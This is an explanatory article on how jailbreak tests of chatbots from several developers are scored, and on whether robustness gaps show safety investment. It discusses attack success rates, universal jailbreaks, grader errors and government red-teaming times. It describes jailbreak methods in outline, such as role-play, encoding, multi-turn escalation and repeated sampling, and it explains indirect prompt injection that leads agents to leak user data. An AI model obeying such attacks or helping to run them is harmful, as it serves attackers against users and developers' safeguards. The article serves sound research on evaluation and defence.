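# Jailbreak robustness comparisons between AI developers as evidence of safety investment

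## What a jailbreak test measures and what it is taken to show

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok train their models to refuse certain requests, including requests for instructions on making a nerve agent or for code that breaks into a hospital's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks use a few well-known methods. In role-play, the attacker presents the request as part of a fiction or assigns the model a character. Encoding disguises the wording of the request. In multi-turn escalation, the attacker starts with something harmless and works towards the real request over several messages.

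Researchers, competition organisers and government institutes test how well models withstand such attacks, and some of them publish the results with developers side by side. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of breaking a leading model varied more than a hundredfold between models. Readers often take such results as a ranking of how much each company spends on safety, or how much it cares. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that ran the tests, encourages this reading. "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology," it wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). That may well be right, but inferring a company's choices from a test score takes several steps, and at each one, developers can differ for reasons unrelated to spending.

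### Success rates and universal jailbreaks

Getting an answer from a model counts as a jailbreak only if the developer did not want the model to give it. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the institute's specialists attack a model by trying to extract answers that violate the company's own policies. Models also sometimes answer forbidden requests that are undisguised. The rate at which this happens is the model's baseline compliance, and it must be subtracted from the score before the remainder measures resistance to attack.

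Indirect prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though news reports tend to treat them as the same. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while it works for a user. The agent may then leak the user's data or spend the user's money. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has separate results for each problem, and a good result on one is no substitute for a result on the other.

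The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which someone judges the attack to have succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the procedure formally. A tester starts with n harmful requests, P₁ to Pₙ. An attack τ turns each request into a new prompt. The target system L, running under settings φ (its standing instructions, for example, or how much randomness goes into its answers), returns a response. A grader J, who may be a person, a keyword search or another model, marks the response 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request:

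ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ); φ), Pᵢ )

The tester picks the requests, the attack, the grader and usually some of the settings. The reader wants to learn only about L.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive statements from evaluative ones. "Attacks succeeded on 65% of requests for model A and 40% for model B" describes what happened. "Model A is less safe" is a claim about attacks and requests beyond those in the test. The test results support that claim only if the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. A larger sample would not fix that comparison, because the two survival rates cover different periods.

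What a test shows also depends on whether the attacks could change during it. A static attack is fixed in advance, while in an adaptive attack a human or automated attacker revises the attack in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, partly because adaptive ones take far more resources to run across many models and requests, and they acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended targets.

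Many safety researchers care less about single successes than about universal jailbreaks, meaning one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute explains that a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs something like a recipe that keeps working. He contrasts this with a model that said something toxic once (Davies, 2025). Each study sets its own threshold. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 test requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute looks for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and reliably extract answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies therefore can't be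 compared directly.

Published comparisons come in three kinds. In studies with prepared attacks, researchers run the same attacks against every model, as Timm and colleagues did. The industry consortium behind MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* wants to standardise this sort of test. In public competitions, outside attackers try their own methods on a set of models, as in the contest that Davies and colleagues ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. In government tests, an institute's specialists attack a system, often in cooperation with its developer, and may record how many hours they took to break it.

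### The safeguards around a hosted model

Safeguards are everything a developer uses to prevent misuse, and developers layer them so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this by its standard name, defence-in-depth.

Before a model exists, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this approach "capability limitation". The developer can then use feedback to teach the model to decline harmful requests, which is known as refusal training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's models, treats this kind of training as the first line of defence but one that cannot yet stop all misuse.

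The next layer consists of classifiers, which are separate models or probes that screen inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity for harmful content. According to the Gemini paper, they are now standard on frontier models, but those that read text can add considerable delay and computation, so developers have turned to probes of internal activity, which need less computation.

Developers supplement these layers with measures aimed more at users than at single messages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes offline abuse detection, stricter refusals for accounts the company considers higher-risk, and a round-the-clock team that responds to newly discovered jailbreaks. Other developers may ban malicious users or pay outsiders who report jailbreaks. When a developer learns of an attack, it can issue a patch, which is a change to the model or the systems around it that stops that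 attack.

Most outside testers reach a hosted model through its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send it requests. Such a test covers the model's trained refusals and any classifiers that the developer runs on API traffic. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on deployed models, describes Anthropic classifiers that can refuse on the server and return the refusal to the calling program, where a tester can log it. The taxonomy also lists guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, but customers have to write the rules for these, so a test of the API alone doesn't include them. It also lists a filter for child sexual abuse imagery that Google's cloud platform places in front of Anthropic's models, so which safeguards are tested can depend on how the tester reaches the model.

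Jailbreak tests mostly fail to measure the effect of account bans. If a developer would have closed a real attacker's account after forty suspicious prompts, a test that scores responses one by one doesn't count that protection unless the testers themselves are banned. Tests can also miss the effect of data filtering. A model that never learned the dangerous details may comply but get them wrong, and a grader who checks for compliance but not correctness will record a successful jailbreak. Timm and colleagues had their graders look for specific harmful content but did not directly assess its accuracy.

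Developers' own tests often cover even fewer layers. The jailbreak results in the Astra system card come from the main model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI runs in production. Leaving these out can considerably affect a comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI reports as evidence about its model layer. Timm and colleagues attacked the same model through the API and found no universal jailbreak in cyber or any other area. The two tests also used different attacks and measures of success, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference. Even so, comparing the 59% with a rival's API score would mean comparing a model alone with a model protected by additional safeguards.

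GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that current evaluations largely concern model-level safeguards and leave out much of the rest, including access controls and monitoring after release. Since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms and subscription tiers, GovAI wants developers to report on each major deployment separately.

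### From culture to score, and back

A developer's culture affects what it invests in safety. That investment affects which safeguards it builds and switches on, and those safeguards affect how often a tester's attacks succeed. A reader who treats a test result as a sign of safety investment tries to infer both the investment and the culture behind it from the attack success rate alone.

There is decent evidence that robustness reflects investment in safeguards. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their tests to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both deployed by July 2025. They infer this from dates rather than budgets. The UK AI Security Institute, which has worked with the leading developers on their safeguards, also holds that effort and resources mostly determine robustness. However, spending does not protect all models or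 subjects equally. A company decides which of its models get the best safeguards, and a classifier trained to spot requests about pathogens does nothing about fraud, so a good score in biology is evidence of investment in biology safeguards specifically.

Investment here means the staff, computing power and time a developer devotes to safety, and the usefulness it gives up, including through over-refusal (the refusal of legitimate requests). OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen protections, and that it expects the safeguards at launch to create more friction for users than it ultimately intends. The delay and the friction both count as investment, but an attack success rate (ASR) measures neither.

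Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk, including when nobody outside is looking. A company's safety culture can easily be much better or worse than its investment suggests. For example, a company whose government contracts require strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity might hire sixty engineers, screen all its traffic and rank first on the leaderboard, while its managers ignore staff who report problems in any area the contracts don't cover. A smaller competitor with five safety staff and very little computing power might postpone a launch because one junior engineer found a flaw, and tell its customers why, but still rank last because its classifiers are poor. The leaderboard would rank the two companies correctly on investment but in the wrong order on safety culture.

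### Other explanations of a gap

A gap in jailbreak robustness between developers is evidence of a difference in safety investment only to the extent that other explanations predict a different result. Four of these matter most, and each has signs that readers can look for.

Testers choose the attacks, and an attack that works on one model may do little to another. If that choice produced the gap between models, the ranking should change when the tester switches to a different set of attacks, and the model the attackers practised on should do worst. OpenAI's system card reports such a case among the company's own models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which OpenAI says it expected because attacker models had designed those prompts to beat earlier models. If investment produced the gap, the ranking should be steadier, because a developer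 that has paid for several good layers of defence should stay ahead across different types of attack, including attacks its engineers have never seen.

The models may also differ in age or tier, as when a test compares one company's flagship with another's small, cheap model. If this explains the gap in robustness, the gap should shrink when the tester compares flagships from the same few months, and it should look much like the gap between old and new models from a single developer. A gap caused by different levels of investment should remain after this matching. Timm and colleagues offer a partial check, since they also tested the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks there either, which would be unexpected if age alone explained the gap. General capability is another possible explanation, since a more capable model might recognize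 more tricks, but the UK AI Security Institute found very little correlation between robustness and scores on a standard capability benchmark (R² = 0.097).

Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. If a model scores worse because its developer's policy is permissive, it should have high baseline compliance, meaning that it answers many of the test requests without a jailbreak, and it should rarely refuse harmless requests. Its gap with other developers' models should be mostly on contested subjects and disappear on requests that every developer forbids. If the cause is underinvestment, the model should refuse the plain request but comply when a jailbreak is used. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard shows part of this by listing an over-refusal score next to each model's risk score, so readers can spot a model that looks safe because it also refuses harmless questions. However,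 a company that bans something on paper but never trains its model to refuse it will have the same high baseline compliance as a company that allows it, so the two can only be distinguished by their written policies.

Patches are the hardest of the four to separate from investment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A developer's score may therefore depend partly on who reported which jailbreaks, and when. If patches explain a gap between models, the stronger model should resist the exact wording of published attacks but fail against new versions of the same techniques, and its score on a particular test should jump soon after its developer sees the results. If broad investment in defences explains the gap,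 the model should resist the new versions too. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public attacks instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have blocked the originals, which makes the gap they found harder to attribute to patches alone. But keeping a team ready to fix new jailbreaks at any hour also costs money, so a gap caused by patches would cast doubt on whether the developer has built defences that generalise, and much less on whether it has spent anything.

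## Reading the score: success rates, cost to break and grading errors

A reader of a comparison first needs to know what its score counts. Suppose one tester tries each of 100 harmful requests once and gets two harmful answers. A second tester tries each request 15 times, counts it as broken if any attempt works, and reports 26 broken requests. Researchers call both results an attack success rate, and both could come from the same model.

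### Repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 15, this comes to 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%.

Real attempts are rarely this tidy, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The rate for a set of n requests is the average of each request's own chance, where pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt on request i succeeds:

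(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Two models can both score 2% on a test of 100 requests with one attempt per request, even if attacks on model A have a 2% chance of success on every request, while model B always answers two requests and never answers the other 98. With 15 attempts per request, A would score 26% and B would still score 2%. If B answered three requests instead of two, it would look worse than A on one attempt and far better on 15. So single-attempt and multi-attempt scores can rank the same models differently, and a reader can't safely convert one into the other.

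Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, show how much it matters how successes are counted. They sent Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 100 harmful requests 49 times each, under settings that made its answers more or less random. The share of single answers that counted as harmful stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer kept rising with randomness, because requests that had almost no chance of success at less random settings now had a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

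They also criticize a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. Huang and colleagues reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on only 31%. But they drew 392 responses to each request for their own method and picked the most promising one, while they drew only one for the older method. If each draw has a 1% chance of success, 392 draws yield at least one success about 98% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is better.

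Repeating a request is a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with sampling set to be very random, and their grader counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88%, though with a different grader.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first, "conceptual coherence", isn't met when the rates are based on different numbers of attempts. It also isn't met when one reusable attack is compared with attacks tailored to each request, or when attacks tuned on the test requests are compared with attacks that weren't. Researchers often don't explain how they calculated their ASR, and the problem is usually impossible to correct afterwards without detailed logs. If a study doesn't give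 the number of attempts, a reader has no good basis for comparing its score with another study's.

The right count depends on the purpose. A determined attacker can retry, so the success rate over many attempts is more realistic, but only up to the point where the developer would have closed the account.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues count attacks instead of requests. Their score is the number of universal jailbreaks they find.

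Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional framing, and 21 are additions that strengthen a strategy. Another 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together another 500 by hand. All 1,500 were static.

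There are 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose content is dangerous even if the user states no bad intention. Outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical but obviously harmful.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain on each model. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72 requests, and attacks that reached the 75% threshold counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain. The early stages are lenient enough to lose few good attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

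The team tested the flagship models of four developers in the summer of 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 95% interval for the rate | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Published cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 5.0–8.0% | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 1.1–2.8% | 231 | about $278 |
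| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0–0.4% | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0–0.4% | 0 | over $14,200 |

The intervals show which underlying rates are compatible with each count, given that the team drew only 1,000 attacks from a much larger pool. They use the Wilson formula, in which p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of attacks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

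When none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, simpler textbook formulas give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that no attack could ever work. The Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 3.84/1,003.84, or about 0.4%.

Chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of this table. Even if Grok's true rate is at the low end of its interval and the rate for Claude or GPT is at the high end, random attacks are at least 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok. The same calculation gives a factor of about three for Gemini. Grok's and Gemini's intervals don't overlap either, so Gemini was clearly more resistant than Grok.

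The expert-built attacks point to an even larger gap. Of these 500 attacks, 77% were universal on Grok, 46% on Gemini, and none on Claude or GPT. The upper limit for Claude and GPT is therefore about 0.8%, and Grok's rate is nearly a hundred times that. However, one person built all 500 attacks and reused the techniques that tended to work, so they are much less independent than the random attacks. The gap between two weak models also depends on the attacker. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random attack, but only 1.7 times as many under expert attack.

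The 75% threshold hides partial failures. A model on which hundreds of attacks each worked for 70% of requests would score zero, the same as a model on which no attack worked.

### What the dollar figures measure

Judging by the dollar figures, the gap looks far larger: $14,200 is 245 times $58. Most of that extra distance comes from the calculation.

For Grok and Gemini, the published cost is the amount that Timm and colleagues spent on the random attacks, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying that cost by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's cost per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's because Grok had 3.5 times as many jailbreaks (63 against 18) and Gemini's tests cost 1.4 times as much to run. The cost of running the tests depends partly on the price of a query and the length of the answers, so a developer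 could double its cost to break by doubling its prices, without changing its safeguards.

For Claude and GPT, the same calculation would mean dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use a formula from an appendix. It assumes an attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100 requests until one proves universal. The expected cost is roughly:

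price per query × queries per attack × (attacks in the pool ÷ expected successes) × redundancy

Redundancy is a correction for near-duplicate attacks. If ten successful attacks are all variations on one idea, the attacker has found only one weakness, so the correction raises the cost. When no attack succeeds, the expected number of successes is zero and the cost becomes infinite, so the calculation replaces the zero with about 3. This number comes from the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. If something never happens in n tries, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n.

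A bound calculated this way should depend on the price of each model's queries. Yet the published tables give the same bound, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain in which random attacks found no universal jailbreak. These are Claude and GPT in all five domains, and Grok and Gemini in biology. The bound also stays at $14,200 when the hypothetical attacker skips the eight-request screen, even though skipping it makes Grok several times more expensive to break. The figure therefore shows only that the search found no universal jailbreak, and can't be used to judge whether Claude is more robust than GPT, or whether either has better biology safeguards than Grok.

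By a rough calculation, the method accounts for a factor of about 21 in the 245-fold gap. If a model had cost as much to test as Grok, about $3,650, and had no universal jailbreaks, its bound under the rule would be a third of that bill, or about $1,200, which is 21 times Grok's $58. The remaining factor of about 12 comes from the prices and testing schedule behind the $14,200. Timm and colleagues don't list a price per query for each model, so that factor can't be split further.

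The appendix also applies its formula to Grok and Gemini, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No jailbreak found | Gap between Grok and the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ÷ jailbreaks found, all domains together | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | 245-fold |
| Screen first, then confirm (median of five domains) | $164 | $393 | over $14,200 | 87-fold |
| Confirm every attack without a screen (median of five domains) | $925 | about $3,300 | over $14,200 | 15-fold |

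The redundancy correction accounts for part of the drop from 245 to 87, but the published totals don't show its size separately. The headline figures leave out this correction, which can only raise the cost to break of models that have jailbreaks. The ranking is more stable than the ratios. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, Grok still had the lowest cost to break, followed by Gemini, and the other two models had no jailbreaks.

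In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI writes that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because its $58 figure is for an attack that is universal in a single domain, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok. The announcement also puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, but the appendix gives $206 or $954, depending on how the attacker tests. FAR.AI adds that the figures assume an attacker with its own tools and aren't market prices.

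The leaderboard is good evidence that flagship models from two developers resisted a broad set of prepared attacks far better than those from the other two. Anyone using it to argue about investment should quote the counts and their intervals, because a 245-fold difference in the cost to break a model does not mean a 245-fold difference in robustness, and it is even weaker evidence of such a difference in budgets.

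### Grading errors

All these counts depend on a grader, and this is where Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition, measurement validity, usually fails. Suppose that attacks truly succeed on a share α of requests. The grader recognises a share h of the real successes (its hit rate) and wrongly flags a share f of the failures (its false positive rate). The score it produces will on average be:

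expected ASR = h × α + f × (1 − α)

Using the same grader for every model doesn't solve the problem, because h and f can differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on half the requests for each of two models, and the grader correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. The first model scores 46%, because the grader has h = 76% and f = 16% on its answers. The second scores 60%, because the grader has h = 90% and f = 30%. The second model looks less safe only because more of the grader's errors on its answers count failed attacks as successes.

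Changing the grader can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older test of a single attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based grader, the attack's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

More recent graders also disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, two newly released graders differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the small models DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. *MultiBreak* also compared two other graders with human judgments. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini did so much less often but agreed with the human judgments less overall. Some disagreement comes from decisions researchers make before grading starts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six graders,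 counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes, which another team might not do. It also runs most of the graders on a model without the usual refusals, because an ordinary model may refuse to grade harmful text.

Timm and colleagues use three automated graders, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The first scores how far the answer complies, and the second whether it addresses the actual request. The third checks it against a list of harmful details, which the team compiled from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers. An answer counts as a success only if it passes all three. To test the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders agreed with them on 89% of the answers, counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These rates include corrections from a second review, which could remove errors but not find new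 ones because it covered only the answers where the graders and people disagreed. Before that review, the two error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

The graders missed similar shares of successful jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). False positives ranged from none in 100 answers for Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.6% for Gemini, and the confidence intervals for those two overlap. So there's little sign that the graders favoured a developer. But the sample contained no confirmed jailbreaks of Claude or GPT, so the miss rate for those developers is unknown. It also didn't include answers from Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

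Missed successes are still unlikely to explain the zeros. In the final labels, people found no jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the graders had been missing many successes on these developers' models, that sample should have included some.

The misses probably affect the counts for the weaker models. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Yet 385 of the 500 expert-built attacks passed the 75% threshold on Grok, so the misses are probably concentrated in particular attacks or in borderline answers. The labelled sample also had roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers from Grok and Gemini. The full test will have had different proportions, and therefore different error rates.

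This matters most in biology, where the graders missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a perfect attack would score only 67% and never count as universal. The misses can't be entirely even, because the same graders recorded universal biology jailbreaks on an earlier Grok model, but the absence of any on Grok 4.5 is still less certain than it looks. There is separate evidence that the defences are real, though. When the team sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them for Grok and 97% for Gemini before the model generated anything.

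A score can also be invalid because the requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from an earlier study, which had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category. Complying would have clearly violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, which means that much of the reported success was ordinary helpfulness. The experts who reviewed the technical requests for Timm and colleagues mostly agreed that they were harmful, but agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with legitimate industrial ones.

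For similar reasons, Chouldechova and colleagues advise against comparing a model's scores across subjects. Nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests, so those in one subject may be much harder than those in another. A model may look more robust on biology than on cyber simply because the biology requests were harder to answer.

### Whether jailbroken answers are accurate

Even when a grader correctly judges that a model complied, the model's answer may not help an attacker. Earlier research found a "jailbreak tax", meaning that models perform worse when attacked.

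Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, for five Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers who had worked against real safeguards, and tested the models on multiple-choice science questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. For each jailbreak, they kept the best result from ten ways of asking the question, as an attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

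A major reason is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used encodings, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The loss also depended on the task. Across all models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, but 12.0% on biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on an agentic task.

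The researchers work at Anthropic and tested only Anthropic's models. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test is also easier than writing a working laboratory procedure, so the loss could be larger than 7.7% for the work an attacker cares about. Still, the trend across models means that when a small model and a flagship have the same ASR, the successes against the flagship are probably more useful to an attacker, so the equal scores understate the danger from the flagship. Lower accuracy is unlikely to affect comparisons among flagships much. Timm and colleagues cite the finding as a reason not to rely on bad answers as a safeguard, and doubt that accuracy could offset the large differences they found.

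### Measuring the change under attack

All the scores so far count successes under attack. The alternative is to measure how much worse a model gets when someone attacks it, which also removes its baseline compliance from the result. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, do this by sending each request twice, once in plain form and once with a jailbreak. They call the difference the resilience gap:

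resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

One test covered eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. Role-play attacks were among the most effective, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding attacks did so less than 15% of the time.

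The results behind this average vary widely. The mean gap for the three smaller models was about 21 points. Three of the five large models (Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused because of it. They also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the disguised request, in which case the harmless answer has nothing to do with safety, or that the graders failed to decode a harmful answer. The data aren't enough to determine which of these happened, so a negative gap is weak evidence of good safeguards.

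A small gap can also result from a high unsafe rate before any attack, because models that already answer many plain requests have less room to get worse. Under attack, unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. By the gap alone, the sexual content safeguards look better, even though their unsafe rate was higher both with and without an attack. Readers need both rates, not just the difference. The 11.08% also isn't typical of harmful requests in general, because a request qualified for the test only if at least two of 12 models had answered it unsafely in an earlier screening.

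The benchmark's graders are much less accurate than FAR.AI's. On a set of hand-labelled answers, they passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. By the formula for expected ASR, a grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe-answer rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, yet the measured rates are 11% and 19%. The labelled answers must therefore have been harder to grade than most of the benchmark's answers, or different in some other way. They came from only 15 requests, and one person labelled most of them. The true error rates in the published results are unknown, and if they are higher for attacked answers than for plain ones, grading errors account for part of the resilience gap. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise.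 They consider the graders stable enough to rank the models, but accept that errors may not cancel out evenly between models.

A more basic limitation for comparing the big AI companies is that the benchmark contains no hosted models such as Claude or Gemini, so it doesn't measure the classifiers and other safeguards that those companies put around them. The only OpenAI and Google models it includes are ones they have released for anyone to run.

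Maple and colleagues also warn against comparing their result with version 0.5 of the same benchmark, which found a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The models, requests, attacks and graders all changed between the two versions, so the drop from 19.8 to 7.57 points is not good evidence of rapid progress in safety. The three smaller models have a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure, but several large models have small or negative gaps that lower the new average.

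## Reading tests by human attackers: government institutes and public competitions

FAR.AI and MLCommons both tested models with attacks fixed in advance. Human attackers can adapt to each refusal, which is closer to what a determined criminal would do and changes what testers can measure. Some government specialists record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, while public competitions record how many attempts succeed.

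Both scores depend heavily on the attackers. A specialist may need ten minutes with a working attack they already know, but a day if they have to invent one. Competitors paid for every success will behave differently from those paid for being first. Before comparing two developers on such a score, a reader needs to know who attacked, what they stood to gain and what they already knew.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

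In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. AISI's specialists found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, though some systems were harder to break than others.

The best-known result compares two systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took ten minutes of an expert's time for the first system and over seven hours for the second. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. These times therefore measure how hard it was to find a jailbreak, not how much harm an attacker could do with it. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

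Davies adds two more comparisons in his talk.

| What differs | Faster | Slower | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biology requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

The gap in jailbreak times between subjects within one model is about three times as large as the gap between developers. Comparing one company's time in biology with another's in fraud therefore mostly measures the difference between the subjects.

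Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and a simple calculation shows how rough it can be. Suppose that a specialist has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching, which means that search times follow an exponential distribution. If two models are equally hard to break, and the searches take T₁ and T₂, then the share T₁/(T₁ + T₂) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is then:

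P = 2/(1 + r)

For a tenfold gap, this probability is 2/11, or 18%. For the 42-fold gap between ten minutes and seven hours, it is about 5%. If each published time comes from a single search, luck alone could fairly often produce a gap as large as the one between developers. The institute also published only a selection of its results, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had until then mainly shared its findings with governments and AI companies. A reader can't tell whether the published pairs are typical.

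The type of attack that worked is better evidence than the time it took. An already public attack broke the first system, while the second required a new one, and luck in searching is less likely to explain that difference than the difference in time. However, the ten minutes may mean only that the developer hadn't blocked one known attack. If it had, the specialists might have needed hours to break a system that was otherwise no stronger.

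The attackers also improve. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. Seven hours by a team with two years' experience is a harder test than seven hours by the same team when it started. Comparisons over time therefore tend to understate how much the safeguards have improved, although this matters less for models tested within a few months of each other.

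### Whether company effort explains the gap

According to the UK AI Security Institute, differences between recent systems are "usually driven by" how much effort and resource a company has put into building, testing and deploying defences, and by which systems it chooses to give its most advanced safeguards. The institute is in a good position to judge because it works with developers.

Outsiders can't check this judgement. The report doesn't name the developers in its comparisons and has no figures for their staff, computing power or budgets. Its introduction says the report aims to illustrate trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". A reader who uses the figures of 30 minutes and five hours to argue that one named company invests less than another has to guess which company each figure describes.

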